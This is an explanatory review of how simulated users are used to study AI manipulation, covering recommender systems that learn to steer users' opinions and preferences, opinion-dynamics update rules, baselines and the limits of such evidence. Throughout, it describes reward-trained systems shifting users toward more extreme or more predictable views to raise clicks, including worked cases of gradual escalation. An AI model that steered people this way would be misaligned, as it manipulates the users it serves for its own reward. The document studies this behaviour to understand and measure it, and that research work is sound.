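# What simulated human users can and cannot tell us about AI manipulation

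## What a simulated user is and how a manipulation study uses one

A simulated user is a formula or program that stands in for a person when researchers train or test an AI system. Engineers use simulated users to try out search engines, chatbots and recommender systems (software that picks someone's next video, article or product) without recruiting anybody. Researchers who study AI manipulation use them to test whether a system rewarded for people's clicks or approval will learn to change those people so that the clicks and approval come more easily.

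A simulated user can be as simple as three numbers or as complex as a language model. In *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, Balog and Zhai (2025) divide simulators into three groups. The first uses hand-written rules and probability models, the second learns from records of real behaviour, and the third uses large language models (LLMs, the networks behind chatbots) to play a person. Hand-written rules are easy to inspect and adjust, but rigid. An LLM can hold a conversation, but it may do things no person would do, and researchers find it hard to limit its reasoning to what a human could do.

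### Why researchers simulate

The direct experiment would expose real people to an AI system and see whom it harmed. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested a Google DeepMind model on 10,101 real participants. But they consider it indefensible to induce real harm in a human experiment, so they measured milder effects, such as changes in belief and willingness to commit money.

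Studies of real users also face a measurement problem, which would remain even if ethics boards allowed every experiment. A platform may have a complete log of what its users clicked but no record of what they wanted. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a main reason for simulating users, because a researcher who wrote a user's preferences can read them at every step and check whether a method for detecting preference shifts works.

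Developers also want an answer before release. They can learn little from an old recommender's logs about how people would behave under a new one that shows different things, because the logs omit many of the factors behind people's choices. *RecSim* (Mladenov and Hsu, 2019) presents Google's simulation platform partly as a way to test such systems before live experiments affect anyone.

### The loop

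Nearly every study of this kind runs the same cycle. The system shows or says something. The simulated user's response rule, which governs its outward behaviour, produces a click, a rating or a reply based on the user's current state. The update rule then changes that state. The system receives a reward that depends on the response, adjusts its behaviour, and the cycle repeats. RecSim calls the response rule the "user choice model" and the update rule the "user transition model".

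Let *u*ₜ be the user's state (opinions, preferences, moods) at step *t*, and *a*ₜ what the system shows. The response rule gives the probability of each response *c*ₜ given *u*ₜ and *a*ₜ. The update rule gives the next state *u*ₜ₊₁ from *u*ₜ, *a*ₜ and, in some models, *c*ₜ. The reward is a function of *c*ₜ. The system usually observes only its own actions and the responses, and never *u*. With an LLM-simulated user, one network produces the replies, any change of mind has to come from the growing transcript, and neither rule is written down.

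The learning method is often reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The system's horizon is the number of future steps of reward it takes into account. A system with a horizon of one is called myopic because it chooses the response with the highest immediate reward and ignores how that choice affects the user afterwards.

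### One user, two rounds

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes a small political news recommender with simulated users simple enough to follow the loop by hand. One of them, a "moderate left" user, clicks on a left-wing article with probability 0.3, a centrist one with probability 0.25 and a right-wing one with probability 0.1. The response rule consists of these three probabilities and the random draw that determines whether the user clicks. The update rule applies only to articles from the opposing side. For this user, a right-wing article multiplies the chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a polarisation factor, which the paper requires to be above 1 on average. Suppose, for illustration, that the factor is exactly 2.

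In round one, the system shows a right-wing article. If the user ignores it, as is likely, the reward is 0. The update rule still applies and raises the chance of a left-wing click from 0.3 to 0.6. In round two, the system shows a left-wing article, the user clicks, and the reward is 1. After many such episodes, the system has learned that a right-wing article followed by a left-wing one earns an average of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 clicks, while two left-wing articles earn 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. So a system with a horizon of two opens with the article the user is least likely to click, while a myopic system opens with the left-wing article because its immediate chance of a click is higher (0.3 versus 0.1).

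The finding depends on the factor, *p*, and on the number of rounds. Over two rounds, the detour does better only when 0.1 + 0.3*p* exceeds 0.6, which requires *p* above about 1.67. If *p* is 1.5, the detour yields 0.55 over two rounds, which is less than 0.6, but 0.1 + 0.45 + 0.45 = 1.0 over three, compared with 0.9 without it. If *p* is 1, the user never changes, so showing the right-wing article lowers the total over any number of rounds and the finding disappears.

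### Influence, steering and manipulation

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as influencing a user if the user's preferences develop differently than they would have without it. Almost anything people use will do that. Steering is the narrower case in which the system changes the user in a way that raises the system's reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommender that is rewarded for predicting clicks. It can earn more reward by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. The second is steering, and Krueger and colleagues would often call it a form of cheating, though they add that a system's effects on its own audience are not bad in themselves.

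Whether steering counts as manipulation is a separate question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often define manipulation as influencing someone in pursuit of a goal without their full awareness or understanding, but researchers disagree about how to distinguish it from legitimate influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found that existing definitions draw on four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Researchers can learn a good deal about incentive and intent from a simulation, but much less about covertness and harm.

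A system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour raises its reward in training. In the two-round example, the incentive is the gap between 0.7 and 0.6. An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, because a system with too little data or training may never find the plan with the higher reward.

In the 2023 paper, a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects its objective. This does not imply that it has a mind or moral status. The criterion is meant to exclude accidents, such as a recommender showing one right-wing article while exploring at random. A recommender that reliably shows right-wing articles to left-wing users, and left-wing articles to right-wing users, looks more intentional. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a useful sign of intent is whether a system adapts its behaviour to keep its influence when circumstances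 change. Simulation suits this kind of test unusually well, because a researcher can set the polarisation factor to 1, retrain the system, and see whether the right-wing articles disappear.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. On this account, someone who knows is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent and coerced if they do not. The criterion does not apply to the moderate left user, which consists of three probabilities and cannot be aware or unaware of anything. A researcher could ask an LLM-simulated user whether it noticed anything, but its response rule would produce that answer too. Real people are also hard to question about this, because they can be wrong about how a system works, and asking whether it changed them may itself prompt a yes.

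Harm is the hardest criterion to apply. The 2023 paper reviews one definition under which an action harms a person if they would have been better off on balance without it, so applying it requires comparing what happened with something that did not. Some apparent manipulation also does good. Making organ donation the default raises registrations because people tend to leave defaults alone, and a tutoring program that chooses the order of maths exercises is meant to change what pupils believe.

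The mathematics of a simulation cannot settle whether influence is welcome, because that judgment depends on the story attached to the numbers. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Before the change he rates such influence at −100, and afterwards at +100. Most readers will side with the earlier Bob, but they point out that a different story with exactly the same numbers can make the influence look welcome.

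Akbulut and colleagues consider manipulation wrong mainly because of how it influences people. They define it as bypassing or degrading a person's capacity to reason, which they consider a harm even when the attempt fails. Their definition leads to two separate measurements: propensity, how often a system uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, how far it changes what people believe or do. Under this definition, the word "manipulation" fits poorly when the simulated user is a formula with no reasoning to bypass, and researchers who use such users directly observe steering.

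### Shifted compared with what?

Researchers need a baseline to judge whether a user's opinions or preferences have shifted, and whether the shift is excessive. A baseline is a course of opinions or preferences over time that they can compare with the user's. Three baselines are in common use, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same user.

The simplest baseline is the user's starting point. Carroll and colleagues use it in their 2022 study of preference shifts but call it very crude, since people change their minds all the time without being manipulated. A news service that leaves its readers better informed would fail this test. Worse, a system that loses reward for every departure from the starting point has an incentive to keep its users from changing. Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve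 them, and they often prefer the former.

A less strict baseline is the course the user would have taken under random recommendations, which the 2022 study uses as an approximation to "natural" change. Ideally, the comparison would be with a person who could survey all content and choose freely, but no such person exists, and random recommendations at least remove the recommender's agency. It is unclear, though, what counts as natural. Carroll and colleagues raise four possibilities for what would replace the recommender: random posts, posts in order of date, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all. They also note that the natural course may itself lead towards more polarised views.

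A study can also examine what the system does instead of the user's final state. Kasirzadeh and Evans compare the learned policy with the one the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two policies ever differ, the system is exploiting its influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn a similar comparison into a training method. They mark part of the user's state as "delicate", meaning hard to write a reward for and easy to abuse, and reward the system only for effects that do not pass through that part. They replace the delicate part's values with those it would have had under a default action.

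These baselines differ for the moderate left user, who has a factor of 2. Random recommendations include a right-wing article one time in three, so by round two they raise the average chance of a left-wing click from 0.3 to 0.4.

| Shown in round one | Chance of a left-wing click in round two | Change from starting point | Difference from random course | Same choice as a learner that cannot affect the user? |
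|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing article | 0.6 | +0.3 | +0.2 | No |
| Left-wing article | 0.3 | 0 | −0.1 | Yes |
| Random article | 0.4 on average | +0.1 | 0 | One time in three |

The right-wing opening fails every test. The random recommender's shift of 0.1 fails against the starting point but passes, by construction, against the random course. The left-wing opening leaves the user exactly where they began, so it passes against the starting point. It fails against the random course because it prevents a drift towards polarisation that is treated as natural under that baseline.

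Comparing policies can also miss some of a system's influence on the user. Suppose this user instead grew fonder of whatever they saw. A system that could not affect them would still show left-wing articles, so a system that did the same would pass, even though the user moved steadily left. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge such side effects and consider their method safe only where undirected influence is unlikely to do damage.

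### What a simulation can be evidence for

A paper that reports that a simulated system manipulated its simulated users may be making any of three claims, which need very different evidence: that manipulation can arise, that it arises under stated conditions, or that it will occur as often and as strongly among real people as it did in the simulation.

One working example is enough to show that a system can learn to steer its users, and the simulated user can be as crude as the author likes. Carroll and colleagues describe their toy examples as proofs of existence. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) argues that probing a recommender doesn't require very realistic user models, because simple ones can still expose what it does in extreme cases. An existence proof refutes the claim that the learning method rules out steering, but it doesn't show how likely steering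 is. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge this limit in their own result, which they say contributed less to understanding how tampering would appear in a real setting.

A conditional claim needs a comparison in which only one thing varies. One example is the claim that, over two rounds, steering is advantageous if the polarisation factor is above 1.67, which is true whatever real readers are like. Krueger and colleagues stress that users in their simulated news environment shift by construction, so the shift itself is not a discovery. They found that a change in the training method can make the shift faster or larger. The 2022 preference-shift study likewise states that it uses a setup chosen so that a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may not have this property. Readers can be misled if they take such results without their conditions.

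Regulators and developers most want the claim about real people, and more simulation alone cannot supply it. Someone has to find out whether the factor for actual left-wing readers is 2, 1.2, or below 1 because the opposing article softened their views. The response rule also has to be checked against real people. For chatbots, counting manipulative tactics is not a substitute, since Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of such tactics (propensity) did not consistently predict their efficacy in human participants. A simulated user can support a claim about real people only to the extent of its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches them on a stated measure. Simulators do not always aim for this, and Mladenov and Hsu write that a high-fidelity simulation of all user behaviour is not an explicit goal of RecSim.

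## Users who average opinions or ignore distant ones

The polarisation factor in Kasirzadeh and Evans's news recommender is specific to that study. Most researchers who simulate users with opinions take their update rule from older work by statisticians and social scientists on why people who talk to each other do or don't end up agreeing. Three rules are common, and all of them represent an opinion as a number on a scale and move it toward other people's opinions. The rules weren't designed for recommenders, so a modeller adds the recommender as an extra member of the group, whose "opinion" is the slant of the content it shows.

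### The three update rules

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the simplest rule in 1974, as a way for a panel of experts to pool their estimates of an unknown quantity. Each expert replaces their estimate with a weighted average of everybody's, including their own, and the panel repeats this. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, write the DeGroot model as

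*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *a*ᵢ₁*x*₁(*t*) + *a*ᵢ₂*x*₂(*t*) + … + *a*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ(*t*)

where *x*ᵢ(*t*) is person *i*'s opinion at step *t* and *a*ᵢⱼ is the weight *i* gives to *j*. Weights cannot be negative, and each person's weights add up to 1. If any two members of the group both give some weight to a common third, the whole group ends in agreement.

Agreement is what a panel of experts wants, but it makes for a poor picture of politics. Robert Abelson complained in 1964 that a very broad class of models ended in universal agreement, and asked what one would have to assume to get a community that stays divided. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen offered one answer in 1990, in a model of social influence that keeps people partly tied to their first opinion:

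*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *g*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − *g*ᵢ)[*a*ᵢ₁*x*₁(*t*) + … + *a*ᵢₙ*x*ₙ(*t*)]

The number *g*ᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the anchor. At 0, the model is the same as DeGroot's. Hegselmann and Krause repeat an example from Friedkin and Johnsen in which four people's opinions start at 25, 25, 75 and 85. The third person listens to nobody. The opinions end at 60, 60, 75 and 75 with anchors, but would all end at 75 with the same weights and no anchors.

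Bounded confidence models give a different answer to Abelson. People still average, but only over opinions within a set distance *d* of their own. In Hegselmann and Krause's version, each person moves at every step to the plain average of all opinions within that distance. In *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (2000), by Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, people meet in random pairs, and each moves part of the way towards the other if their opinions are close enough. They wanted to study opinions that are a matter of degree, since most earlier models allowed only yes or no. They justify the cut-off by supposing that people who are too far apart do not bother to discuss, perhaps because of conflicting interests, social pressure or a failure to understand each other. Everybody converges on the average when *d* is large, but the population splits into camps that no longer influence each other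 when it is small. On an opinion scale from 0 to 1, there are roughly 1/(2*d*) camps.

With the same starting opinions, a population can reach consensus at one confidence limit and split at a larger one. That formula suggests otherwise, and in *Bounded Confidence Revisited* (2023) Hegselmann reports that he and Krause had wrongly believed that a wider limit always brings a population closer to consensus. For any given set of starting opinions, only a finite number of limits affect the outcome. An algorithm can list them all, but it has to use exact fractions, because even a tiny rounding error can put a person on the wrong side of somebody's limit. *Universality and Invariance in Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics* (2025) takes up the same approach and proves three conjectures about the model. If a simulated user follows this rule, a result at one confidence limit is weak evidence about what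 happens at nearby limits.

### One source, three users

Suppose a user's opinion is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 might mean full support for banning cars from a city centre. A recommender keeps showing the user content with an opinion of 0.9. The user gives that content a weight of 0.1 and hears from nobody else.

Under plain averaging, the user's next opinion is 0.9 times their present one plus 0.1 times the content's 0.9. Each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the first takes them from 0.2 to 0.27. After *t* steps the opinion is 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.9ᵗ, which is 0.66 after ten steps and 0.81 after twenty, and it keeps approaching 0.9. The weight affects only the speed, so a user who gave the content a weight of 0.01 would still approach 0.9, but about ten times more slowly. Hegselmann and Krause state the general result that, in the long run, only the starting opinions of people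 who listen to nobody outside their own circle matter. A recommender that shows fixed content counts as such a circle by itself, so the user's starting opinion doesn't affect where they end up.

With an anchor of 0.1, the user's next opinion becomes 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (0.9 × present opinion + 0.1 × 0.9), or 0.101 + 0.81 × present opinion. The user stops moving at 0.101/0.19, or about 0.53, however long the system keeps showing the same content. Even content at 1 would take the user only to 0.58. A stronger anchor holds the user closer to 0.2, so the user would stop at 0.84 with an anchor of 0.01 and at 0.26 with an anchor of 0.5. When the content stops, the anchored user drifts back to 0.2, whereas the plain averager stays wherever the content left them.

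A user at 0.2 with a confidence limit of 0.25 ignores content at 0.9, because it is 0.7 away, and never moves. If the system instead keeps its content 0.25 ahead of the user, each item is just close enough to count and moves the user by 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. After 22 steps the user is at 0.75 and the content has reached 1, the end of the scale. The content stays there, and the user closes a tenth of the remaining gap at each step. After nine more steps, 31 in total, the user has passed 0.9 and is at 0.903.

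| Update rule | Content fixed at 0.9 | Content kept 0.25 ahead, up to 1 | Random content, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Anchored averaging (anchor 0.1) | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Bounded confidence (limit 0.25) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5, very slowly |

The table shows each user's final opinion. The last column is the random baseline, where content is drawn uniformly from the whole scale. Content at 0.9 leaves the plain averager 0.7 from their starting opinion, but only 0.4 from where random content would have left them. For the anchored user, the differences are 0.33 and 0.19.

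The update rule largely determines whether a user can be steered and how. The fastest way to move a plain averager is to show them the most extreme content at once. Content at 1 takes them past 0.9 in 20 steps, compared with 31 for the gradual approach. With the anchored user, the gradual approach does worse than fixed content, because the user stalls at about 0.43 and the content stalls 0.25 above that. Only the user with a confidence limit has to be moved gradually. If a researcher simulates such users and finds that a system learned to escalate in small steps, that finding largely reflects the confidence limit built into the simulation.

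The limit's protection is also fragile, because it depends on the user giving distant content a weight of exactly zero. At a weight of 0.01, fixed content at 0.9 would bring the user within range after 103 steps, and they would then move at the normal speed. All three rules also assume that people either move towards what they hear or stay where they are. Opposing articles drive Kasirzadeh and Evans's users away, which gives a system another way to shift their opinions.

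### A recommender that learns from clicks

The example says nothing about why a system would show such content. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, supply a reward by letting the user click. They model one reader and one news aggregator. The reader's opinion *o* lies between −1 and 1, and every article takes one side completely, so its position *p* is either −1 or +1. The update rule is a form of anchored averaging:

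*o*(*t*+1) = *α* *o*(0) + *β* *o*(*t*) + *γ* *p*(*t*)

The weights *α* (on the first opinion), *β* (on the present one) and *γ* (on the article) add up to 1. This version does not reduce the article's weight to account for the anchor, so with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the user in the earlier example would stop at 0.55 instead of 0.53.

Under the response rule, the probability of a click is ½ + ½*op*. A reader with an opinion of 0.3 clicks on a favourable article with probability 0.65 and on an opposing one with probability 0.35. A neutral reader clicks on half of all articles, and a reader at either extreme clicks on every article that agrees with them.

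The aggregator starts by showing one article from each side. After that, it tracks the share of clicks each side has received and shows the side with the higher share with probability 1 − *ε* and the other side with probability *ε*. In most of the simulations, *ε* is 0.05. Setting it to 0.5 makes the recommendations completely random, which Rossi and colleagues use as their baseline.

In nearly every run one side comes to dominate the feed. The reader's expected opinion then settles at

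[*α* *o*(0) ± *γ*(1 − 2*ε*)] / (*α* + *γ*)

with a plus sign if favourable articles dominate and a minus sign if opposing ones do. One of their examples has a reader who starts at 0.3, with weights of 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15. The formulas give the first three rows below. The last row is the same reader with the article's weight set to 0, so that nothing they see can change them.

| Feed | Final opinion | Share of articles clicked |
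|---|---|---|
| Mostly favourable | 0.6 | 77% |
| Mostly opposing | −0.3 | 63.5% |
| Random | 0.15 | 50% |
| Mostly favourable, to a reader who cannot change | 0.3 | 63.5% |

Without the update rule, the reader's opinion doesn't shift, but the aggregator still gets half of its gain in clicks. Learning what the reader already likes raises the click rate by 13.5 percentage points over random recommendations, and it rises another 13.5 points because the reader becomes more extreme and clicks more. A reader who starts at exactly 0 clicks half the time, whatever is recommended, until their opinion moves, so for that reader the whole gain comes from changing their opinion.

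The reader in the second row began mildly in favour and ended mildly against, and Rossi and colleagues show a simulated run of this kind. Such a reversal starts with luck in the first few clicks. If opposing articles happen to do well early on, the aggregator shows more of them. A reader with a fixed opinion would soon correct the tallies by ignoring these articles, but this reader comes to agree with them, so the tallies end up matching the reader's new opinion. The aggregator gains nothing from the reversal, because it gets the same 63.5% as it would from a reader who stayed at 0.3. Only readers with a strong enough first opinion are safe from such a reversal. The threshold is (*γ*/*α*)(1 − 2*ε*), which is 0.9 here.

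Random recommendations reduce the effect at a price. If *ε* rises from 0.05 to 0.25, the favourable feed's distance from the random course falls from 0.45 to 0.25, but its gain in clicks falls faster, from 27 points to 10. Rossi and colleagues derive a relation between the two that does not contain *ε* at all. If *Δ* is the shift in opinion compared with random recommendations, the gain in clicks is

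½(*α*/*γ*) *o*(0) *Δ* + ½((*α*+*γ*)/*γ*) *Δ*²

For a given reader, this aggregator cannot raise clicks without a corresponding shift in opinion. Tuning the randomness only changes where it falls on the tradeoff between clicks and opinion shift.

Rossi and colleagues assume that readers absorb every headline, including those they do not click on, so that any distortion in what readers take in comes from the aggregator and not from their own preferences. This assumption may seem to favour the finding, but it probably doesn't, since they expect a stronger effect if only clicked articles counted. The link between extreme opinions and clicks, however, follows directly from the response rule and the aggregator's catalogue, which contains only extreme articles. A moderate reader clicks less because nothing in the catalogue suits them. The model also leaves out friends, who may matter more. The paper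 cites research on Facebook in which people's social connections filtered political content more than the algorithm did.

### When individuals move and the population does not

Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, keep the same update rule but let content take any position on the opinion scale. They simulate a population of users with the same weights but different starting opinions. The reward falls as the distance between content and opinion grows, so a moderate who sees moderate content yields the same reward as an extremist who sees extreme content. The recommender repeats the item that has earned the highest reward from each user so far, and every few steps it tries a new one drawn at random.

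The model has an exact solution when the recommender tries only one item. Each user then sees one randomly drawn item forever, and their opinion settles somewhere between that item and their first opinion. The first opinion's weight in the final one is *η* = *α*/(1 − *β*). If starting opinions and content follow the same bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the population's final spread is *σ*√(*η*² + (1 − *η*)²), and the typical (root-mean-square) distance an individual moves is √2(1 − *η*)*σ*.

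With no anchor, *η* is 0 and the final distribution is identical to the first. Yet the typical person has moved 1.4*σ*, more than the spread of the population, because people have in effect swapped places. With *η* at 0.1, the spread shrinks by 9% and the typical move is still about 1.3*σ*. As *η* approaches 1, nobody moves and the discrepancy between individual and population change disappears. In simulations with regular exploration and weak anchors, Lanzetti and colleagues also found that individuals moved most in the settings where the population changed least. This pattern faded as the anchor grew stronger.

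A series of opinion polls that samples new people each time could miss all of this, so a study that reports only the distribution of opinions in a population cannot rule out large effects on individuals. But a large effect on individuals doesn't show that the recommender is steering them, because in the case with an exact solution, the recommender makes a single random draw and no choices after that.

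The choice of baseline matters here as well. The population looks unchanged from its starting point, but very different from how it would look if everyone saw a new random item at every step. For that case, with no anchor and a weight of 0.8 on the present opinion, Lanzetti and colleagues' formula gives a final spread of only a third of *σ*, because varied items draw everyone towards the middle. Against that baseline, the recommender that sticks to one item per person has left the population three times as spread out.

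### More than two kinds of content

Rossi and colleagues allow two positions and find that opinions become more extreme. Lanzetti and colleagues allow infinitely many and find populations that barely change. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, treat the number of available stances as something to vary. Their 500 users scroll through short videos, and each video takes one of a set number of stances, evenly spaced from −1 to 1. A user watches some fraction *w* of a video with stance *c*, and the update rule gives the video more influence the longer they watch:

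*x*(*t*+1) = 0.9[*wc* + (1 − *w*)*x*(*t*)] + 0.1*x*(0)

Users can also like a video, dislike it or do neither. For each user, the recommender scores each stance by the user's past likes and watch time and by the stance's recent popularity with all users. It shows high-scoring stances more often. Davidson and Ye ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps, on a population with mostly moderate opinions and on one that was already divided.

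With two stances, both populations became much more polarised, and the recommender kept likes and watch time above 90%. With three to nine, opinions moved closer together. A single stance, usually at or near neutral, tended to go viral, and the population gathered around it. With 11 or more, there was content close to each user's starting view, and opinions hardly moved.

That last finding holds for a moderately selective recommender, but variety stops protecting these users when the system personalises too strongly. A single number controls how strongly the system favours high-scoring stances, and in these runs it was 7. When Davidson and Ye raised it to 16 and above in separate runs with 21 stances, the moderate population did polarise. Opinions lay about 34% further from the average, and a measure of extreme opinions rose by about 69%. With 11 stances, opinions also grew more polarised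 when the recommender gave popularity less than half of the total weight.

One source of the pull towards the extremes is the response rule. The fraction watched is 1/(1 + e^(−5*xc*)), which depends on the product of the user's opinion and the video's stance, not on the distance between them. A user at 0.3 therefore watches 61% of a video that matches their view exactly and 82% of a video at 1. Likes do depend on distance, so this user is almost certain to like the matching video and likes the extreme one about half the time. The recommender counts both, so part of its score rewards content more extreme than the user. Davidson and Ye acknowledge that neutral videos get low engagement however well they suit the viewer, and leave a better watch rule to future work. Until someone tries one, it is hard to know how much of the polarisation at high selectivity would remain. When Davidson and Ye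 raised the anchor's weight from 0.1 to 0.8, the recommender's effect became much smaller but the patterns stayed similar.

### Choosing who meets whom

In all these models, users interact only with the recommender. *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization* (Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2019) studies a platform that shows people to each other. It uses Deffuant and colleagues' pairwise version of bounded confidence: two people meet, and if their opinions are within the limit, both move to the midpoint. The chance that two people meet is proportional to the distance between their opinions raised to the power −*b*, where *b* sets how strongly the platform favors pairs with similar opinions. At *b* = 0, meetings are random, as in the original model. At *b* = 1, a person is five times as likely to meet someone whose opinion is 0.1 away as someone whose opinion is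 0.5 away.

Selection divided populations that would otherwise have agreed. With a confidence limit of 0.35, random meetings led 500 people to a single shared opinion, but more clusters began to appear once *b* reached 1.3. With a limit of 0.32, there were close to two clusters at *b* = 1.6. With a limit of 0.2, the population already formed two clusters under random meetings and moved towards three with selection. The average distance between people's opinions also rose.

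Selection also makes opinions take longer to settle, because a meeting between two people who nearly agree removes very little disagreement. With a limit of 0.4, the number of meetings needed grows roughly as the exponential of *b*^3.4, so a population with *b* at 1.6 needs about 140 times as many meetings as one that mixes at random.

If the confidence limit is 1, so that users listen to everyone, the population always ends in one cluster, no matter how strong the selection is. The lasting split therefore depends on bounded confidence, but the delay does not. Sîrbu and colleagues point out that a real population may never have time to reach such a slow agreement, so an observer could see separate camps either way. Luan, Ancona and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, found that Reddit and Twitter users interact within a narrower range of opinions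 than chance would produce. This doesn't establish that they have confidence limits, because it doesn't show whether they influence each other's opinions.

*Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments* (Pansanella, Sîrbu and colleagues, 2023) adds media outlets with fixed opinions to the same model. An outlet at the extreme end of the scale drew in the entire population when the confidence limit was 0.5, but only part of it at lower limits. When people often encountered a moderate outlet, small extreme groups survived, which the researchers had not expected. The outlet quickly pulled in everyone within range, so those further out lost the neighbours who might have drawn them gradually towards the middle.

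Selection by similarity made it harder for a one-sided outlet to win over everybody, and Pansanella and colleagues conclude that recommenders may partly shield a population from propaganda. But their outlets never adapt, much like the source fixed at 0.9 in the earlier example. A user with a confidence limit could ignore that source, but had no defence against content that started near the user's own opinion and then moved.

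### By-product or steering?

Pansanella and colleagues describe open-minded populations as more easily manipulated, and Sîrbu and colleagues introduce their model by remarking that platforms select content to maximise use. Neither model contains a system that earns anything. The researchers set the strength of selection, and it stays the same whatever the population does. Polarisation in these models is a by-product of selection. It is good evidence that showing people others with similar opinions can divide a population with bounded confidence, but it cannot show that a platform has an incentive to divide it.

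Rossi and colleagues' aggregator is a harder case, because it does aim at clicks and more extreme readers do click more. But it repeats what has worked, without considering how an article will affect the reader. For a reader at 0.3, the favourable article is the most likely to get a click now and also makes later clicks more likely. A myopic system and one with a long horizon would therefore both show it, and the reader's move to 0.6 does not distinguish them. In the run where the reader moved to −0.3, the aggregator would have got more clicks by acting differently, so that move is hard to call steering.

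The two differ when moving the user reduces clicks at first, as the right-wing opening did with the moderate left user. Suppose a system serves the user with a confidence limit of 0.25, who starts at 0.2, and that clicks are most likely when content matches the user's opinion. Showing content at 0.45 then loses some clicks now, and it increases total clicks in the long run only if users further up the scale click more than users at 0.2. A system that learns to show this content anyway is being rewarded for changing the user's opinion.

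Researchers can test for this by making users at every point on the scale equally likely to click on content that suits them, then retraining the system. Steering should disappear, because moving users along the scale would no longer get the system more clicks. The clusters in Sîrbu and colleagues' population would form exactly as before, since clicks played no part in producing them.

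## Users whose preferences shift with what they choose

A user who averages opinions absorbs whatever the recommender shows. A utility-based user chooses among the items shown according to how much they currently value each one, and their preferences then change. This gives the system another possible reason to steer users, since some preferences may bring it more reward than others just because the people who hold them choose more reliably.

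### The logit choice rule

The usual response rule for such users is the logit rule. If the items on offer have values *v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*ₙ, the chance of picking item *i* is

exp(*βv*ᵢ) / [exp(*βv*₁) + exp(*βv*₂) + … + exp(*βv*ₙ)]

*β* is the user's sensitivity to value. At 0 the user picks at random, and as *β* grows they pick the best item more reliably. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) traces one version of the rule to the choice theory of the 1950s and a practical problem of selecting highway routes.

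A user choosing between items worth 1 and 0 picks the better one 73% of the time if their sensitivity is 1, and 98% of the time if it is 4. If the system earns the value of whatever the user picks, it averages 0.73 per choice at the lower sensitivity and 0.98 at the higher. So it gains by moving users from preferences they act on erratically to preferences they act on reliably, even if they like the better item equally well under both. If the system loses three units of engagement while moving a user, it breaks even after twelve choices.

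That gain exists only while the worse item is on the screen. A system that could show only the better item would earn 1 from either user, so it would gain nothing by changing a user's preferences.

The rule also lets extra bad items draw insensitive users away from good ones. Adding an exact copy of the worthless item lowers the chance that the user with a sensitivity of 1 picks the good one from 73% to 58%, but only from 98% to 96% for the other user. A real reader might treat two copies of an article as one, but under the logit rule the odds between any two items never depend on what else is available. McFadden calls this property "sometimes undesirable".

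### Convenient preferences

Carroll and colleagues built their 2022 study of preference shifts around such a gap in predictability. In their simulation, each preference and each item is a direction, which can be pictured as a point on a circle. An item's value to the user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference: 1 if they coincide, 0 at a right angle, and −1 if they are opposite. The recommender shows a slate, a mix of content in certain proportions. The user picks from it by the logit rule, with each item's chance also weighted by its share of the slate. Users cannot decline to choose, which Carroll and colleagues concede is unrealistic.

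The update rule comes from economics. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, propose that people adopt worldviews, which then shape how they judge their experiences. Someone who considers a new worldview looks at what they would do under it and values that at

*λ* × (its worth by the present worldview) + (1 − *λ*) × (its worth by the new one)

A low *λ* means a flexible mind. Suppose an opera lover values a night at the opera at 5 and a football match at 2, but would value the match at 8 after becoming a football fan. Staying an opera lover is worth 5, while converting is worth 2.6 if *λ* is 0.9 and 6.2 if it is 0.3, so only the flexible person converts. Bernheim and colleagues prove that people keep a worldview if *λ* is high enough, provided they enjoy their favourite activity more than anyone else would. But if the opera house closes, football is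 the only night out whichever worldview the person holds, and converting is better at any *λ* below 1. Whoever controls what is available can therefore change what people like without persuading them of anything.

Carroll and colleagues give their users a *λ* of 0.9, which makes them fairly inflexible. The users choose their next preferences by another logit rule, so more convenient preferences are more likely but not certain. To judge convenience, users must predict what the recommender will show next. They overestimate whatever is common now, because the simulation cubes each kind of content's share and then rescales the results to total 100%. A user who sees 60% sport and 40% politics therefore expects 77% sport. This represents availability bias, the tendency to overrate what comes easily to mind. A recommender can thus make it convenient for users to like one kind of content by filling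 the slate with it.

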